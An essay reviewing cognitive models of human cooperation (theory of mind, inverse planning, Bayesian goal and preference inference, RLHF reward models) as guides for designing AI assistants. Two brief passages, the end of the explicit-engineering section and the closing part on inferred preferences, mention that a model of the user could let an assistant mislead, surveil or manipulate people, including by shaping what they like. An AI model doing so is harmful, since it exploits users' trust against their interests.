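# Cognitive models of human cooperation as design guides for AI assistants

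## What it means to design an assistant from a model of human cooperation

Cognitive scientists study how people work out what others want and act together on it, and some have turned these abilities into mathematical models. A number of researchers now propose to design AI assistants from such models. For example, one cook might ask another, "Can you prepare the vegetables while I knead the dough?" Dough and vegetables together suggest pizza, so a good helper slices the tomatoes, leaves the potatoes alone, and has the tomatoes ready when the dough is. A helper who took the request as a literal question about ability would only answer "yes", and one who took it as a plain order might prepare every vegetable in no particular way. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) uses this request to illustrate a program that infers the shared goal from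 the sentence, then uses that goal to choose a helpful action.

A chatbot of 2026 would probably guess pizza too. The requests that people type at work are harder to interpret because more of the context is missing. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations with the assistant Claude from April and May 2026 and found that most users give vague, high-level goals. Something impeded the user's progress in 49.7% of the conversations. In 42.0% of those, or about a fifth of all conversations, the user had underspecified the request and the model had then misread it. A language model labelled the conversations, using instructions that the researchers had tuned on only ten conversations per category, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the overall pattern is the same as in the kitchen example.

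A designer who starts from human cooperation has to choose which parts of it to copy. Participants in *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), a study of how people hand over long pieces of work, wanted more from an AI than a "literal executor". They preferred to keep correcting it as it worked because they feared it would follow their words blindly. But they also wanted to avoid the social effort of dealing with a human colleague.

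### Theory of mind and joint intention

The helper in the kitchen relies first on theory of mind, the ability to infer what another person believes, wants and intends. The psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term when they asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. They called it a theory because nobody can observe beliefs or wishes directly, and because assuming that others have them lets us predict what they will do.

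Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, four short videotapes of a human actor in a cage struggling to get at bananas. The bananas hung too high, for example, or lay outside the bars behind a box. The trainer froze the last seconds of each tape and left her with two photographs, only one of which showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. Sarah picked the solution in 21 of 24 trials, compared with about 12 expected from guessing. Premack and Woodruff thought she credited the actor with a purpose and chose what served it. They conceded that this experiment alone could not decide the matter, because she might have completed a familiar sequence of events or picked what she would have done in the actor's place. More than twenty years later, Call (2001) still described the answer as elusive. The same difficulty applies to machines, because a correct choice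 does not reveal how the chooser arrived at it.

Collaborating with someone takes more than understanding their intentions. In *Understanding and sharing intentions*, Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) reviewed evidence that great apes understand a good deal about what others are trying to do but do not collaborate as small children do. They argue that apes lack joint intention, a shared goal that partners pursue as a group, each expecting the others to do their part. Their criteria, adapted slightly from the philosopher Michael Bratman, are that the partners respond to one another, that each has the goal of doing the thing together and both know this, and that they coordinate their plans closely enough for either to help with the other's part. For example, when two people open a box, one holding it steady while the other cuts, each needs to understand both jobs.

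Parts of this appear very early in childhood. In one experiment, an adult exclaimed over something, asked a child of 12 or 18 months "Can you give it to me?" and gestured vaguely towards three objects. The adult and child had already played with two of them together. The children handed over the third, which was new to the adult. They used what they knew about the adult's experience to choose it, since neither the words nor the gesture identified the object. Linguists call this pragmatic interpretation, which means using the speaker's goals and situation to understand an utterance.

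A goal can also include who does the work. Tomasello and colleagues imagine a child walking up to a closed box with her new scissors. An adult who opens the box first has helped her if she only wants it open, but not if she wants to cut it open herself. Assistants often face the same problem. A student who asks about a proof may want the proof itself or may want to learn to write one. In Shao and colleagues' sample, the assistant did some teaching in 117,544 conversations, nearly half of the total, so designers can't treat users who want to learn as exceptions.

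Tomasello and colleagues meant their theory as an account of human motivation. They think people want to share goals from infancy on. Designers can borrow the theory's structure without settling whether a machine could want that. The structure consists of a common goal, a representation of both partners' roles, and a readiness to help the other partner with theirs.

### Forward models and inverse models

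To borrow the structure of human cooperation, an engineer needs it in a form that a computer can run. A cognitive model is a mathematical or computer model that explains how people think or choose. According to *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026), such a model must take the same inputs as a person in an experiment, produce the same kinds of output, such as choices or reaction times, and match the data that researchers collected from people.

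What would an engineer do with one? Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, distinguish two directions in which such a model can run. A forward model goes from mind to behaviour: given what a person believes and wants, it predicts what the person will do. A cook who wants pizza will knead dough and will not peel potatoes. An inverse model goes from behaviour back to mind, and infers the belief or the goal from the action. The forward model is usually an ingredient of the inverse one, because a natural way to find someone's goal is to try out several goals and see which of them would have led to the observed action. (Most such models allow for some error in people's choices, commonly with a formula known as the softmax.)

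Inverse models are useful to a designer in two ways. The assistant can use one to infer the user's goals. The designer can also use one to predict how a user will interpret the assistant's actions, because people constantly infer goals from actions, including those of machines. Roboticists have applied this second use to movement. They alter a robot's path so that an onlooker can recognize the robot's goal sooner, and they call such motion legible.

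People also adjust their behaviour to an observer, and a machine that ignores this loses information. Ho and Griffiths describe an experiment in which participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal worth ten points. Some colours were safe and others took away two points a step, and only the participants knew which. One group just did the task, while the other also tried to show an anonymous onlooker, through their path, which colours were safe. An algorithm then estimated the value of each colour from the paths alone, and its estimates were more accurate for the ​group that was trying to inform the onlooker.

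The obvious weakness of this plan is the quality of the models. Ho and Griffiths write that engineers ask them for the latest ready-to-use model of human behaviour, and they have to answer that none exists. The oldest formal theory, that people choose whatever has the highest expected value for them, applies to any situation but is false. The long list of biases that psychologists have documented since the 1970s is closer to the truth, but it gives little guidance in a new situation, where it is hard to predict which bias will have the strongest effect.

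A designer could instead drop the theory and let a machine-learning system find the regularities in the data. There is good evidence about how the two approaches compare on one narrow task, predicting which of two gambles people prefer. In a 2015 prediction contest with 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, models by psychologists and economists tended to beat standard machine learning. In a later contest with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine-learning models did better. With more than 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network beat every existing psychological theory. However, a model that mixed several classic theories and fitted their details to the same data did as well as the network, and it needed far fewer examples to reach high accuracy. Theory therefore substitutes for data, and it helps less as the amount of data grows. I expect the same trade-off for assistants, though at different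 amounts of data, because requests for help are much more complex than gambles.

### Engineering the understanding explicitly

Collins and colleagues still propose to use that theory. They want assistants to be partners in thought, which they say requires three things. The assistant should understand the user, including the user's goals, plans, mistaken beliefs and limited time and attention. The user should be able to understand the assistant. And the two should share an accurate picture of the world they are working on. Most developers would accept these requirements, but the proposed method is contentious. Collins and colleagues argue that designers should engineer these properties explicitly, with components taken from cognitive science, rather than leave them to emerge, perhaps in brittle form, from a system trained for something else.

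The assistant keeps an explicit model of the user as someone with beliefs and goals, and updates it by Bayesian inference. It starts with some degree of belief in each hypothesis about the user and shifts towards those that best explain what the user says and does. WatChat, for example, answers programmers who ask why a piece of code gave a surprising result. It searches for the misconception that would have made the programmer expect a different result, then builds an explanation that corrects it, which an accurate explanation of the code alone might not do.

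In CLIPS, the program behind the kitchen example, a language model estimates how likely a person with a given intention would be to say the sentence. The rest of the program weighs the possible goals against each other and plans the help.

The argument for explicit components is partly about control. A person can inspect and edit a written-out model of the user, and a program that tracks several possible goals can detect when it is uncertain which one applies. The formal problems called assistance games also start from this uncertainty. However, the paper offers little evidence that the approach beats the alternatives. It presents a research programme illustrated by separate prototypes, its medical example describes a system that has not been built, and Collins and colleagues acknowledge that some cognitive scientists reject some of the theories involved. They also warn that a model of a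 person that helps an assistant cooperate can equally help it mislead, surveil or manipulate.

### Learning about people from text and feedback

Developers built the language-model assistants in use in 2026 differently, without writing down a theory of the user. In the first stage, pretraining, a large neural network learns to predict how a text continues, using an enormous collection of books, articles, code and online conversations. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a good reason to think that this teaches a model something about minds. It quotes a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story well, a model has to represent what Linda believes, what David wants and how the two conflict. Human writing is full of people acting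 on beliefs and desires, so learning to predict it pushes a model to represent them.

A pretrained model continues documents, and turning it into a dependable assistant takes further training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example requests with good answers, which teaches it to respond to instructions in the right form. But written examples vary in quality, and according to *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025), they often fail to convey people's finer preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is meant to fill this gap. People compare or rate responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and developers then adjust the assistant towards responses that the reward model scores highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this sequence as the canonical recipe, around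 which a broader set of methods has since grown.

One newer method replaces the human rating with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, developers of reasoning and agent systems often skip preference tuning and train directly on such checkable rewards. The guide also stresses that reinforcement learning reshapes attempts a model already makes and cannot reinforce one it never makes. If that is right, an assistant's understanding of people has to come largely from the earlier stages of training. A test suite measures whether the code works, but it doesn't measure whether the code is what the user had in mind unless someone has written that into the tests.

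The advantage of a pretrained model is its breadth. CLIPS needs a designer to specify what goals a cook might have, whereas a pretrained model is trained on text about cooks, lawyers and grieving relatives. On one reading, the gambling experiments also favour pretraining, since no other source of data about people is nearly as large. But an assistant interpreting one vague sentence has very little data about the user who wrote it, and explicit theory helped most when data were scarce. Pretraining may already supply the equivalent of a theory here, or it may supply something that works only for typical users. In 2024, Collins and colleagues thought that language models did not reason about other minds robustly enough to be true partners. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that judgement needs retesting.

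The two routes can also be combined. Liu and colleagues suggest using a cognitive model as a template that specifies which steps a task needs and in what order, with a language model carrying out each step. One such system helps people decide how to word a delicate message. It collects advice, drafts several messages, profiles the recipients, simulates their reactions and picks the best draft. Human judges preferred its suggestions to those of simpler versions. Liu and colleagues argue that even an automatic search for the best arrangement of steps needs a starting point, and that known models make a good one that people can also interpret. They concede that many templates for splitting a problem into parts predate current reasoning models, which can often do the splitting on their own. Thomas Griffiths of Princeton co-authored this paper and both earlier proposals, so the three are not independent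 endorsements.

Hardly anyone, then, defends a purely hand-built assistant. The disagreement is over what explicit models can add to a system that has already learned so much about human behaviour from text. One question is whether a tested model of how people infer goals, divide up tasks and interpret vague requests would improve an assistant's help more than further training would. Another is whether the improvement would justify what such a model exposes about the user.

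## Inferring a person's goal from their actions

Inverse planning, an inverse model in Ho and Griffiths' sense, infers a person's goal by assuming that they plan sensibly. The observer lists the goals the person might have and assigns each a starting probability. The observer then predicts how someone with each goal would probably act, and shifts probability toward the goals whose predictions best match what the person did.

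If the observer assumed perfect planning, a single wrong turn would rule out the true goal for good. Most versions therefore assume noisy rationality, which means that people usually, but not always, choose what serves their goal. The usual formula for this is the softmax:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × Q(action, goal)) / Σ exp(β × Q(a, goal))

The sum in the denominator runs over every action a the person could take. Q is the value of an action to someone with that goal, often the negative of the time or effort needed to reach the goal after starting with that action. The exponential turns these values into positive numbers, and dividing by the sum makes them add up to one. β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best.

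Bayes' rule then runs the prediction backwards:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

For example, suppose someone in an office kitchen is equally likely to want tea, which is on the left, or coffee, which is on the right. A step left has a value of −2 if the goal is tea and −4 if it is coffee, because anyone who steps the wrong way has to walk back. A step right has the reverse values. With β = 1, a tea drinker steps left with probability e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁴), which is 0.88, and a coffee drinker does so with probability 0.12. One step left therefore raises the probability of tea from 0.5 to 0.88, and a second step with the same values raises it to 0.98.

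With β = 0.25, the same two steps raise the probability of tea only to 0.62 and then 0.73. Each step left multiplies the odds of tea by e^(2β), which is about 7.4 for the reliable walker and 1.65 for the erratic one. An assistant that sets β too high will therefore be overconfident about the person's goal.

The softmax models random slips. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) describes a system that infers goals from situations described in words. It uses this common formula, with the caveat that it leaves out other ways of being only roughly rational. The system also starts with higher odds for goals close to the person, on the assumption that people are more likely to adopt them.

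### Testing the model against human judgements

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people infer goals in this way. They showed 16 participants animations of a dot moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals, A, B or C, and told them the dot was an intelligent alien. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The 99 animations varied the position of goal C, the route and the wall in the alien's way.

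When the alien walked around a solid wall, participants thought goals A and B were about equally likely. When it took the same path but a gap in the wall offered a shortcut to B, they rated B much less likely. An alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. Inverse planning predicts this result because it compares the path taken with the other paths the alien could have taken.

A second experiment, also with 16 participants, showed the alien's whole path and asked what its goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 participants watched an alien reach its goal from one or more starting points and then predicted its route from a new one. Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with three versions of inverse planning and with a simple rule that the goal is whatever the alien last moved towards. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average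 judgements.

| Assumption about the goal | Judging partway | Judging in hindsight | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Rule of thumb: the last movement | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The correlation of 0.97 is only slightly higher than the 0.96 for the rule of thumb. On most paths the two make the same prediction, because people tend to walk towards what they want. The better evidence for inverse planning comes from a small set of trials where they disagree. In these trials, the alien's latest step fitted A and B equally well, but the alien had earlier walked around the wall instead of through the gap. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The rule of thumb, which doesn't take earlier steps into account, predicted about equal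 ratings.

No single version in the table fit best in every task. People seem to allow for changes of mind in one task and for errands along the way in another, so a designer would have to decide which to expect. The best-fitting β also varied, from 0.5 for the winning model in the hindsight task to 5 in the route task. Baker and colleagues suggest that this is because the hindsight task was harder, its instructions made the aliens sound less predictable, and the paths in the route task were cleaner. An engineer therefore can't rely on a single human value of β.

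### Adding beliefs and costs

The maze model assumes that the alien can see everything. Real people act on what they believe, so in 2017 Baker and three colleagues extended the approach to include beliefs. In their scenario, a hungry graduate student looks for a food truck on a campus where some parking spots are out of sight. The model infers from the student's path both which food the student prefers and where the student thought the trucks were. A student who walks past one truck, looks round a corner and comes back was probably hoping for a different truck. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) says the model's judgements match people's very well, though two of that paper's four authors also worked on the 2017 model.

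People also take account of effort. The naive utility calculus is a theory that we understand other people by assuming that they weigh rewards against costs:

utility = reward of the outcome − cost of the action

Someone who walks past a nearby café to reach a distant one must like the distant one enough to make up for the extra walk. Someone who stops at the nearer café reveals much less about their preference. *The Naïve Utility Calculus as a unified, quantitative framework for action understanding* (Jara-Ettinger, Schulz and Tenenbaum, 2020) presents a probabilistic model of this reasoning that infers costs and rewards together, and reports that it predicted people's inferences with quantitative accuracy. The model also distinguishes desires, goals and intentions, so it can handle longer stretches of behaviour involving several objects.

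An assistant benefits from distinguishing an action's reward from the time or effort it takes. A user who never runs a program's tests may not care about them or may find them too slow. Offering to run them helps only in the second case, and a model that infers only the user's goal can't tell the two cases apart.

### The cost of planning for every goal

To predict how a person would act under each goal, the observer has to solve the person's planning problem once per goal. That is easy in a small maze. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) also tried a simulated computer intrusion with 20 possible goals and around 10³⁰ possible states. The standard method computes in advance how good each action would be in every state, for every goal. On many of the paper's problems, this calculation had not converged after a million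 iterations.

Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) infers a person's goal by assuming that they can plan only so far ahead. In this model, the person does a limited amount of search, picks a promising intermediate point, heads for it, and plans again on arriving or when something unexpected happens. The limit varies at random and the search is noisy, so the plans contain mistakes.

SIPS keeps a set of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. When the person acts, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the action and drops those that have become very unlikely. It extends a plan only when the person has gone past the plan's end, so most steps require little new computation.

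This design also lets SIPS recognize goals from failed attempts. In one maze, a character needs keys to reach a blue gem. It uses its first key on the nearest door without noticing that it should have collected two others, and gets stuck. SIPS still infers that the character wanted the blue gem. The softmax treats errors as slips in single actions, so it works poorly when someone starts on a poor plan and then turns back, because undoing a step looks like ordinary noise. In a pilot study with eight people and ten paths, SIPS correlated with average human judgements at 0.89, against 0.51 for a softmax-based method. The sample is small, but the gap is large, and the softmax's treatment of errors offers a clear reason for it.

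The gain in speed depends on the size of the problem. In the gem mazes, SIPS averaged 0.86 seconds per step and the standard method averaged 154 seconds. Three-quarters of the way along the path, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 74% of cases, while the standard method was still no better than chance at picking among the three gems. But in a taxi puzzle with only 125 states, the standard method was faster and ended up more accurate.

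Many of the test paths came from the same kind of planner that SIPS assumes, which favours SIPS. Paths from five human volunteers were a fairer test. On these, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem mazes and 73% in a word-building task with five possible goals. Zhi-Xuan reports in *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming* (2025) that SIPS now runs faster than real time with hundreds of possible goals.

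### Writing the model down

Someone also has to program all this for each new situation. Chandra and colleagues point out that the food-truck program mixes the code for noisy choices and changing beliefs with code for walking distances and brick walls. A programmer who wanted to reuse the psychological part for another task would have to separate it from the rest.

They propose to put the psychology into a programming language called memo, whose basic vocabulary includes "chooses", "thinks", "wants" and "observes". One line describes a man named Ali who picks a bar after work and cares about quality and distance:

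`Ali: chooses(b in Bars, wpp=exp(quality(b) - distance(b)))`

The abbreviation "wpp" stands for "with probability proportional to", so this line is a softmax with β = 1. Suppose Zoe doesn't know where Ali works. The programmer puts Ali's choice inside a "thinks" block that belongs to Zoe, leaves his workplace open, and adds an "observes" line for the moment she meets him in a bar. The program can then calculate the probability Zoe should assign to his working nearby. This inverse planning takes only a handful of lines, and the same vocabulary can also describe several people who reason about one another.

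The memo language also rejects programs in which someone acts on information they don't have. For example, if Zoe wants to meet Ali but doesn't know where he is, she can't simply choose the bar he is in. Chandra and colleagues wrote a program with a similar mistake in WebPPL, a more general language for probabilistic models. It ran without an error and put the chance that Zoe and Ali would meet at nearly 100%. The researchers say even experienced programmers often make such mistakes. An assistant with the same bug would assume that users know things they don't.

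But memo contains no facts about bars or campuses, so the programmer still has to supply the possible actions, their effects and what each is worth. Chandra and colleagues see this as a virtue because they want a theory of mind that is separate from knowledge of the world. For someone building an assistant, most of the work is supplying what memo leaves out, including the list of goals.

### Goals that nobody listed

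Everyday goals are too many and varied to list in advance. A person who opens a spreadsheet may be doing their taxes, planning a wedding or checking a colleague's figures. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that SIPS considered only finite sets of goals, although people can pursue infinitely many.

An incomplete list of goals can make the model confident in a wrong one, because Bayes' rule divides belief only among the goals on the list. Suppose the person in the kitchen is walking left to open a window, a goal that isn't on the list. After two steps, the model with β = 1 still gives a 98% probability that they want tea.

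A partial repair is to add an entry for "something else", under which a step either way is equally likely. This detects behaviour that fits none of the listed goals, but not an unlisted goal that looks like a listed one. Suppose "something else" starts at 10%, with tea and coffee at 45% each. If the person steps left, right, left and right again, "something else" rises to 39%, which is a useful warning. But if they take two steps left towards the window, it falls to 7% and tea rises to 92%.

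It would be better to come up with possible goals while watching. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) presents a version of SIPS that does this and tests it on a game in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. The word could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks allowed, which left between 145 and 807 candidates per round. The program suggests words that would complete the letters stacked so far, then uses inverse planning to discard those that don't fit the player's moves. If the stack reads "ink", for example, the program might suggest "pink". If the player then puts a "t" on top of the "p", "pink" becomes unlikely, because someone spelling it would have left the "p" free.

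One hundred people played the same game, and the researchers measured how far the model's guesses overlapped with theirs, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The combined method scored 0.35, compared with 0.31 for exact inference over every candidate word and 0.30 to 0.32 for completion alone. These differences are modest, and two halves of the human sample overlapped at only 0.44. The analysis left out more than a fifth of the responses, from people who hadn't updated their guesses as instructed. The best match to people came from a version that kept only two guesses at a time. If people get by on so few, a full list of goals may be unnecessary, provided that the right ones come to mind.

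A person's goal is easy to infer when they are spelling a word, because a dictionary lists the possible goals and half a word strongly suggests the rest. For everyday goals, a language model is the natural source of suggestions because its training is so broad. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes a system, LAIP, that prompts a language model for hypotheses about what a person wants and for how likely each available action would be if a given hypothesis were true. LAIP then applies Bayes' rule to the answers using ordinary arithmetic.

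In the first test, someone walks past a Chinese restaurant towards a Japanese one, finds it closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. The sensible conclusion is that this person likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. LAIP gave this hypothesis, one of 20 that GPT-4o had written, a probability of 48%. GPT-4o gave it 1% when asked directly, and 12% when a single prompt told it to go through all of LAIP's steps. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned back anyway, LAIP gave the hypothesis almost no weight. It moved much of the probability to vaguer ones, including the hypothesis that the person chooses at random, which played much the same role as "something else" in the kitchen example.

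In a test closer to daily life, Carol wants to book a restaurant for her co-worker Alice, whom she has watched choose food on four occasions. On three of them, illness or a lack of options kept Alice from choosing what she likes. LAIP assigned a 37% probability to her two true preferences, Thai and Indian food, compared with 5% for the language model alone, which mostly concluded that she likes plain food. The test used only one invented scenario, with a second language model playing Alice.

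On a broader benchmark about people searching for objects in an apartment, LAIP with GPT-4 answered 67.5% of the questions about goals correctly, compared with 34% for GPT-4 alone and 74% for people. When the person searching had a false belief, LAIP scored only 46.6%, compared with 76.7% for people. An earlier system that paired a smaller language model with an explicit planner scored 68% on those questions. Listing plausible goals is evidently not enough if the system predicts poorly what someone would do under each one.

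Language models therefore largely answer the objection that goals can't be listed, but a goal that the model never proposes still gets no probability. Gelpí and colleagues warn that the proposals may be stereotyped. This matters more for an assistant than for a puzzle, because the list is most likely to miss the goals of users with unusual aims. LAIP also queries the language model separately for each hypothesis at every step, which takes a lot of computation as the list grows. Proposing new goals as evidence comes in, as the word-game program does, would help with both problems, and Gelpí and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

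The experiments used GPT-4 and other models of its generation, so the size of LAIP's advantage is out of date. Part of that advantage had already disappeared with GPT-4o. Smaller models did much better when Bayes' rule was calculated for them with ordinary arithmetic, but GPT-4o did about as well when it worked out the probabilities itself. GPT-4o still benefited from having to consider each hypothesis separately. Current reasoning models may do that unprompted, but an explicit list of goals would still be easier to inspect and edit.

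## Learning preferences from imperfect choices

A goal is what someone wants now, and a preference is how they rank outcomes in general. The person walking left in the office kitchen may want tea this afternoon and still prefer coffee on most days. An assistant that helps with a single task often needs to know only the goal. One that books restaurants and buys groceries for someone month after month needs to know their preferences, and a mistake about them can affect every later task.

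People reveal their preferences mostly through choices, and they choose imperfectly. They hurry, misread the options and give in to temptation. Methods for learning preferences differ mainly in what they assume about such mistakes.

### Turning choices into scores

The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns choices between pairs of options into scores. It gives each option a score s and predicts:

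P(A over B) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B))

This is the softmax for two options with β fixed at 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. With equal scores, people pick A half the time. They pick it 73% of the time if it is 1 point ahead and 88% of the time if it is 2 points ahead. To fit the model, a program searches for the scores that make the observed choices most likely. If people pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, then under the model they should pick A over C 88% of the time, but real choices may not follow that pattern.

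RLHF commonly applies this model to text. Nobody could keep a separate score for every possible response, so the reward model computes one from the request and the response. Its training reduces this quantity across all the pairs of responses that raters compared:

loss = −ln P(chosen response over rejected response)

In the standard version, the reward model has no information about who made each choice, so it fits one score function to all the raters. Suppose they pick A over B 73% of the time. This could mean that each rater picks A about 73% of the time, or that 73% of raters always pick A and the rest always pick B. The fitted score difference is 1 point in both cases, but in the second, an assistant that follows the scores will be wrong every time for more than a quarter of its users.

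The scores also leave out how much is at stake for each rater. If six raters in ten slightly prefer a confident tone and the other four find it seriously misleading, the confident tone still scores 0.4 points higher.

### The preferences of one person

An assistant learning one person's preferences has far fewer choices to learn from. Psychologists usually model this kind of learning with Bayes' rule, as *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) explains. The calculation is the same as in inverse planning, except that the hypotheses are about how much the person values each item, not about a current goal.

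A single choice can reveal a lot if the observer considers what the person gave up. In a 2017 experiment by the psychologist Alan Jern and colleagues, participants ranked 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the person choosing liked a particular sweet, X. Someone who takes X instead of a group containing both A and B probably likes X a lot, but taking X when nothing else is on offer reveals much less. When the items were electric shocks, accepting one shock instead of two revealed little, because almost anyone would do that. The predictions of two versions of the Bayesian model both correlated with people's rankings at 0.98 for sweets, and at 0.90 and 0.93 for shocks.

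### What the choices can't settle

These calculations depend on β, the parameter for how reliably people choose what serves them. Suppose someone picks A over B 73% of the time. Under the softmax model, we can infer from this rate only that β times the difference in value is about 1. If β = 1, A is worth 1 unit more to this person than B. If β = 0.25, the person chooses more erratically, so A must be worth 4 units more to produce the same 73%. If β = −1, the person tends to pick the worse option, and B is worth 1 unit more. Observing more choices between A and B would give a more precise estimate of the 73% but wouldn't show which β is correct.

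A is better than B whether its advantage is 1 unit or 4, but the size matters when the assistant has to weigh A against something else, such as a delay that would reduce its value by 2 units. A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by including the delay in the choices. If the person picks "B now" and "A in ten minutes" equally often, A's advantage exactly offsets the ten-minute wait for any β except zero.

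But β can differ between situations, and it can be close to zero. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted separate values of β for gains and losses to people's choices between gambles, and found that β was moderate for gains and almost zero for losses. An assistant that used the β for gains in both cases would conclude that people hardly care which loss they suffer, even though their choices contain almost no information about how much they care.

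A negative β is a more basic problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function, which gives the value of everything the person could do, and a planner, which turns that reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They prove that even an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation cannot rule out any reward function, because some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function is.

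The paper's main result is that preferring simpler explanations, as scientists usually do, doesn't rule out planners that look as contrived as this one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both parts. By this measure, several absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. In one, the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. In another, the person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment. The sensible explanation, whatever it is, also has a mirror image that takes hardly any extra code, in which the person wants the opposite and plans to get the opposite of what they want. In the example above, this is the case where β = −1.

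These results hold for programming languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones because it has to specify every bias and its strength, including why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their claim seems likely, but the mirror image is a problem even without it, since an assistant that acted on it would give people the opposite of what they want.

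Solving this problem requires assumptions that don't come from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions, because they concern what people plausibly want and what counts as roughly rational. One is that β is positive, which rules out the mirror image in the example. A designer could also study how people plan when their aim is known and assume that they plan the same way when it isn't. People must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wanted and where that person went wrong. The theorem is therefore no reason to give up on learning preferences, but someone has to choose the assumptions, however much data is collected about users.

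### Building in known mistakes

Many human mistakes are systematic, but noisy rationality treats them as random. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) builds false beliefs and temptation into the model of the person. In one scenario, someone on the way to a vegetarian café ends up in a doughnut shop, although another doughnut shop was closer to where they started. An observer who allows only for random mistakes would conclude that they wanted a doughnut and went to the farther shop by mistake. The paper's model can also infer that they meant to eat at the café and gave in to temptation when they got near the doughnuts. Someone who takes a longer route around the doughnut shop probably feels the same temptation and anticipates it.

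The model infers the preference and the bias together, which is a real advance over assuming noise. However, the designer still decides whether the plan or the impulse counts as what the person really wants. The designer also has to know which biases to include. Prospect theory, for example, adds a bias about probabilities. As Ho and Griffiths describe it, the chance of choosing a gamble is proportional to:

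exp(Σ π(p) × u(x))

The sum runs over the gamble's outcomes, u(x) is the value of outcome x, and π distorts its probability p. Someone who overweights small chances may buy lottery tickets without valuing large prizes unusually highly. An observer who leaves out π has to explain the purchase by overestimating u for large prizes.

Ho and Griffiths would like a general theory to replace the long list of biases. They discuss one such theory, resource rationality, in which people choose as well as they can given their limited time and ability to think. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this could in principle explain many biases as sensible shortcuts, but they think using it to infer what people want would be extremely difficult.

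Any model of human mistakes will itself be slightly wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Hong, Bhatia and Dragan proved that a small error in the model can, in the worst case, produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred preferences. But they also found reasonable conditions under which the error in the preferences grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Roughly, the fit to the data must get clearly worse as the inferred preferences move away from the best-fitting ones. Their experiments with simulated and human data supported this analysis. This is encouraging for designers, because improving the model should usually make the inferred preferences gradually more accurate. When β is near zero, though, very different preferences fit the choices almost equally well, so even a small error in the model could greatly change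 which preferences are inferred.

Designers can find some errors in inferred preferences by experiment. Suppose an assistant always lists its own favourite first, and users pick the first option 73% of the time regardless of what it is. A model that ignores the order will infer that users share the assistant's taste, and its confidence will grow as it collects more clicks. Shuffling the list would expose the mistake. Shuffling wouldn't help if the assistant's suggestions had changed what users like, which is a problem of manipulation.

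### How rational language models expect people to be

No one sets β explicitly in a language-model assistant, but its predictions about people still reflect some assumption about how they choose. Liu and colleagues tested five models available in 2024 on 9,831 choices between gambles that people had also faced. A typical question is whether someone would take $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated at 0.94 with the rule of picking the gamble with the highest expected value. People's real choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to people's real choices than its predictions about people were.

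The models did much better at inferring preferences from choices. In the task with the sweets, GPT-4o's rankings correlated with people's at 0.97. People also interpret each other's choices as more rational than they are, so the models matched how people judge others but not how people act. It is hard for users to notice when a model overestimates how rational a choice was. Suppose someone picks an expensive insurance policy because they misread the terms. An assistant that expects people to be rational may conclude that they value the extra cover, and a friend might well make the same mistake.

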